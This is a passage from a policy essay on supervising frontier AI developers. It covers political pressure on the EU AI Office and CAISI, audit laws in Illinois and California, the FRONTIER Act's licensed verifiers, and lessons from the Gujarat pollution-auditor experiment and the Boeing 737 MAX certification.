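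In a review across firms, which bankers call a horizontal examination, the supervisor asks several companies the same question at once. The AI Office did something similar in August when it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Comparing the answers shows which company is unusually careless and prevents a supervisory team from excusing the habits of the company it oversees as normal. Such reviews take staff away from studying individual firms, and the comparison can't be completed until every company has replied.

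Having several agencies supervise the same company is the most doubtful remedy. A company would find it harder to win over several supervisors than one, and a second agency might notice problems the first had excused. But three sets of officials never finished their draft agreement with Silicon Valley Bank, and banks whose examiners alternated were more candid with the stricter ones. Overlap would be safer if any agency could act alone on an urgent danger and the others could review its decision later.

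Other measures have smaller drawbacks. Examiners who work outside the company's offices form fewer friendships with its staff, but they also hear fewer informal remarks. Officials from another agency can review a team's decisions, though this causes some delay. Hiring people with different backgrounds helps if they are willing to disagree, but the EU's experience shows that extra hiring criteria can shrink an already small pool of candidates. Wills also suggests appointing a devil's advocate. At Silicon Valley Bank, where officials kept asking for more proof, the devil's advocate's job would have been to argue for acting immediately.

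### Pressure from governments

The AI Office will mostly supervise American companies, and the US government has objected strongly to earlier European action against them. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. The Trump administration reacted angrily again in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat AI enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

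So far the threat hasn't stopped the Commission from sending requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The threat may have more influence over a decision to restrict a model, because the Commission also negotiates trade for the EU. Its leaders could weigh a model's risks against tariffs on cars. Published criteria for each measure would make such a bargain easier to detect.

The Office also has a conflict of interest. In July 2026 it published proposals for making Europe more competitive in frontier AI, based on a forum that included European developers such as Mistral AI (Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026)). Eighteen days later it began enforcing the law against the same developers and their foreign rivals. In the United States, a single agency once both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it in 1974 partly because of that conflict. The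 EU could move enforcement to a separate body, but this would probably delay the first cases.

In the United States, the government itself has put pressure on CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer writes that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, without a public explanation (Collins 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

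By November officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress its findings. Others hope the arrangement will bring CAISI more influence and money. It lacked influence before. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export order of June 2026, yet its results apparently made little difference. However, if CAISI can't publish its findings, outsiders can't check whether the government follows its advice.

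Congress could require CAISI to publish its findings, and fund it through a levy that the White House couldn't easily cut. Protecting its head from dismissal would be harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not shield the single director of a powerful agency from being fired by the President.

Companies can also pressure a supervisor through the politicians who control its budget. The political fund Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and aimed to discourage AI regulation. But Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the fund received no new donations in its latest quarter and that groups favouring AI safety had become major spenders.

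### Restraining the supervisor

An independent supervisor could use its power arbitrarily. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges that supervisors have real power, sometimes with limited accountability. The least burdensome restraint is a duty to give written reasons. The EU already requires each information request to state its legal basis and purpose. When officials restrict a model, they could give the company full reasons at once and later publish a summary that omits trade secrets and instructions that would help an attacker.

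Appeals are harder to design. Since 1994 US law has required bank regulators to let banks appeal to officials who did not make the original decision. Banks seldom do so, as Julie Andersen Hill found in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015). A company that must deal with the same examiners for years may prefer not to challenge them. Appeals to a separate panel that decides within two weeks would suit AI better, because a model can lose much of its commercial value in a few months. An urgent restriction should normally remain in force until the panel decides.

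A supervisor also needs a limited remit. AI raises issues of privacy, discrimination, copyright and jobs, and legislators would be tempted to assign them all to a body that already had deep access to the main companies, which would distract it from severe risks. A legislature could name the risks that justify inspection and leave the other issues to other regulators, which would need enough staff to handle them.

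Supervisors can reduce the risk of leaking companies' secrets by collecting fewer of them. They could examine a model's weights on the company's premises and take away only their notes, so that no one could steal the model by breaking into the agency. Some secrecy is unavoidable, and it can hide a supervisor's failures as well as a company's plans. US banking law addresses this problem by requiring an inspector general to investigate the supervisor's performance when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. Such an investigation followed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. A serious AI incident could trigger a similar inquiry, which would also cover warnings that officials received and did not act on.

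## Private auditors as an extension of the supervisor

A government that cannot hire enough examiners can require companies to hire private ones. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a general scheme for this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). (Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such auditors would check.) In their model, the government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each company covered by the law must contract with one of these regulators, which writes detailed requirements, checks that the company meets them and, if the government allows it, collects fines.

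Private regulators would compete for customers and could offer a cheaper service or a faster test. They could not compete by being lenient, because each would keep its licence only if it showed that it had achieved the outcome the government had set. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this idea and expects AI agents to let small teams of auditors do far more work.

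Private auditors appeal to an understaffed supervisor because their number can grow with the industry. A developer that doubles its training runs pays for more audits, so the supervisor doesn't need more money from parliament or an exemption from civil-service pay scales.

The scheme works only if the government can tell whether a private auditor is achieving the outcome, which is very hard when the outcome is avoiding a rare catastrophe. Suppose each client of a good auditor has a 2 per cent chance of a disaster every year, and each client of a bad one has a 10 per cent chance. If both auditors have four clients for three years, the bad one has a 28 per cent chance of having no disasters, and the good one has a 22 per cent chance of having at least one. Officials therefore have to judge auditors by their methods, which requires some of the expertise the government was short of.

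### The audit laws of Illinois and California

No American audit law or bill described here lets private auditors fine a developer. Auditors check and report, and enforcement stays with officials.

| Measure | Who approves the auditor | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor can see | Who gets the report | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, annual audit | Nobody | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | A possible fine if the company broke its own framework |
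| California SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency | Any company that wants an audit | Whatever the contract allows | Whoever the contract names | Nothing under this law |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Normally the audited company | Whatever the contract or another law allows | The audited company | Nothing under this law |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit of large developers | Nobody | The developer | Necessary records, staff and systems | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy | A possible fine if the company broke its own framework |
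| FRONTIER Act, verification of very large developers | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer chooses, and regulations will cover funding | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time | A written reply from the developer, and referral for an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions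 protect the developer's secrets but make it harder for anyone to recheck the auditor's work.

The auditor reports whether the developer met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. The statute, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, does not require anyone to assess whether that framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe, so a developer could follow a weak framework and still pass the audit.

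State officials also have no general right to the full report. The developer sends them a redacted copy, and if they ask for access, they are still entitled only to a redacted version. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a company breaks its framework, and up to $3 million for later violations, but may first have to work out what happened from a report missing its most revealing passages. A lawsuit could probably force the company to hand over the rest.

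California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state until the start of 2028 to decide how an auditor can earn the title of "independent verification organisation". The state must also write procedures for suspending auditors who have conflicts of interest, misrepresent their work or fail to protect the secrets they hold. The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary, and under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verifier. Verifiers must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found inside companies.

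A developer might still want an audit because, if someone claims its model caused harm, a court may treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant, though not decisive, evidence. This gives careful companies a modest incentive to be audited, but careless ones have a reason to avoid an audit that could produce evidence against them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, as the bill's source. The version it analysed would have created a state commission, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency.

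AB 1405 covers auditors who check compliance with California law. From 2029 they must register, pay a fee and describe their qualifications and methods, but the state does not test their competence. SB 53 does not require audits, so few audits of frontier developers may need a registered auditor at first. Auditors may not assess systems they helped build, and nobody who held a relevant job at a company in the previous 12 months may work on its audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after it ends.

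Even a register costs money. The state agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's annual budget.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, comes closest to Clark and Hadfield's model. Large developers would have an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, including those for models they use only internally. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

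Under the bill, safety measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very loose, because a verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass deaths, and two competent verifiers could reach opposite answers. Developers could then favour whichever verifier valued the benefits most highly, leading verifiers to compete on leniency, which Clark and Hadfield's regulatory model is supposed to rule out.

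The reporting rules are much stronger than the state ones:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the company can't edit it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done, or will do, about each recommended correction.
3. The verifier has another seven days to say whether those steps are enough.
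4. Within 30 days of receiving the first report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If a new capability or other information invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can read the unredacted report, order an extra assessment at any time and require someone to reproduce a verifier's findings.

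A developer could be fined for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or reply on time. But the penalty clause does not clearly cover a developer that replies on time and then refuses to fix the problem. The bill requires the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this requirement appears among the rules for verifiers and probably concerns them, not developers. Unless the danger was imminent, the main pressure on the developer would be publicity.

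Verifiers would have a strong incentive to report weaknesses in writing. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer did not make. Some verifiers might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

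The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless victims prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, a single disaster could bankrupt any auditor, and insurers might refuse to cover the work. But the immunity leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main deterrent to carelessness, and the government would hesitate to revoke one of only two or three licences.

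Checking the verifiers would also require public money. The June draft that preceded the bill gave the licensing role to CAISI and, as Broadband Breakfast reported, provided $300 million over three years, ten times CAISI's current annual funding. It also required all large developers to undergo licensed audits every six months. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic who called this an "aggressive auditing regime". The July bill requires the six-monthly reports only from the very largest companies.

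### The Gujarat experiment

Under all of these measures, the company can choose its own auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator.

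The economists worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They randomly placed 233 plants in a new system and left the other 240 to choose and pay their auditors as before. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team revisited some plants, without warning the auditors, to repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned more if their readings were accurate.

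Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

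The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would make a typical plant cleaner than about 58 per cent of plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely, for example by closing them, made the largest cuts. Accurate reports therefore seem to have reduced pollution partly because a public body could act on them.

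The experiment supports changing who selects AI auditors. A plant in Gujarat could influence its auditor without a result-based fee, because it could hire somebody else the next year. The bans on such fees in Illinois and California would therefore not have solved Gujarat's problem. A supervisor could remove the threat of replacement by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

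Random assignment would be less useful with five developers and perhaps three qualified verifiers. If one verifier had a conflict of interest and another lacked the right expertise, only one would be left to assign. The supervisor could instead choose a verifier for each company, publish its reasons and change the verifier every few years. With so few companies, researchers also couldn't run a similar experiment to test whether the arrangement worked.

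Rechecking is harder to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. AI has no equivalent limit, and a model's score can depend heavily on the tools and time that testers give it. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on a saved copy of the model, under the same conditions, to check whether the verifier had reported the results honestly. The FRONTIER Act's power to order that findings be reproduced would allow this. But two teams can honestly get the same result from a test that misses the danger, so the supervisor would also need its own tests that neither the developer nor the verifier had seen.

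### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can go wrong when an agency delegates work and then loses track of it. For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let private engineers approve parts of aircraft designs on its behalf because it can't employ enough specialists. Since 2009, Boeing has run an internal unit to do this work. Boeing paid and managed the unit's members and, until later reforms, largely selected them. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit, and the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50 people.

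The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The aircraft's new features included MCAS, software that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds, but key FAA engineers did not learn the full extent of the change. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

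Delegation was only part of the cause. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training. Those officials were public employees doing their own review. The FAA had also delegated a great deal of work during the previous decade, when US passenger airlines had an excellent safety record. But an international panel found in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. A House committee later disclosed a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure.

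Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people who act for it inside companies and assign them advisers from its own staff. It must also review the important assumptions behind new safety-critical features before it delegates approval, and companies face penalties for interfering with delegated staff. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022.

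Changing the company's culture took longer. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that retaliation against employees who raised concerns was still possible in Boeing's unit. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault. The FAA limited production and did not let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates until September 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The agency could take work back and return it gradually because it still had inspectors who could do it.

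Licensed AI verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's unit because they would work for a separate organisation and could report directly to the government. But under the Illinois law, officials might know too little about a developer's systems to check an auditor's work, as happened at the FAA with MCAS. The developer writes the incident reports and the regular summaries of risks from internal use that officials receive, and it can redact the audit report before they see it. AI models also change more often than aircraft designs, so an annual audit could soon be out of date.

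### When auditors add to public authority

Auditors add to a supervisor's authority when officials can check their findings and act on them. To do so, the supervisor needs to receive the full report when the company does, have a small team that can repeat some of the tests, and have the power to order a correction. It should also choose the auditor, or at least be able to reject or replace the company's choice. Otherwise, a private auditor would be at greater risk of capture than an official, because the auditor's income may depend on keeping a particular client.

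Private audits start to replace public authority when officials accept a certificate and inquire no further. A government may then cut its own testing staff because the auditors' work seems adequate, and lose the ability to notice when it isn't. A company can also cite an audit it has passed to argue against closer inspection. California's laws sensibly state that neither designation nor registration is an endorsement by the state, but customers and judges may still read either as one.

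By these tests, the Illinois audits are a useful addition to the state's reporting rules but a poor substitute for examiners. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would provide much more information, but they would still need a supervisor with the power to intervene early, which Fathom has requested.

The shortage of auditors affects every version. If five developers each needed a team of ten, verifiers would have to find 50 specialists. The AI Office's whole safety unit has 36 people. Organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI invited to study the Hugging Face breach, have some of the necessary skills but are small. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom concedes that independent testing is "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". Fathom benefits from public interest in verification, but it also wants the government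 to license verifiers soon, which makes the admission awkward.

Private salaries could attract people who would never join a government agency, including some who now work for developers, but they could also attract the government's own testers. If a verifier hired ten engineers from CAISI, the country would have no more experts than before, and the government would be less able to check the verifier's work. Auditors increase total capacity only if they train new people or bring them in from elsewhere, so a licence could require each verifier to train recruits and lend some of its staff to the supervisor.

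A shortage of verifiers could also stop the FRONTIER Act's duty to hire one from taking effect. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If no qualified organisation applied, that year would never begin. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report annually on whether the market has enough verifiers, but there is no date by which verification must start even if it does not. Congress could set one, and have government examiners do the work at the developer's expense until a private verifier was ready.
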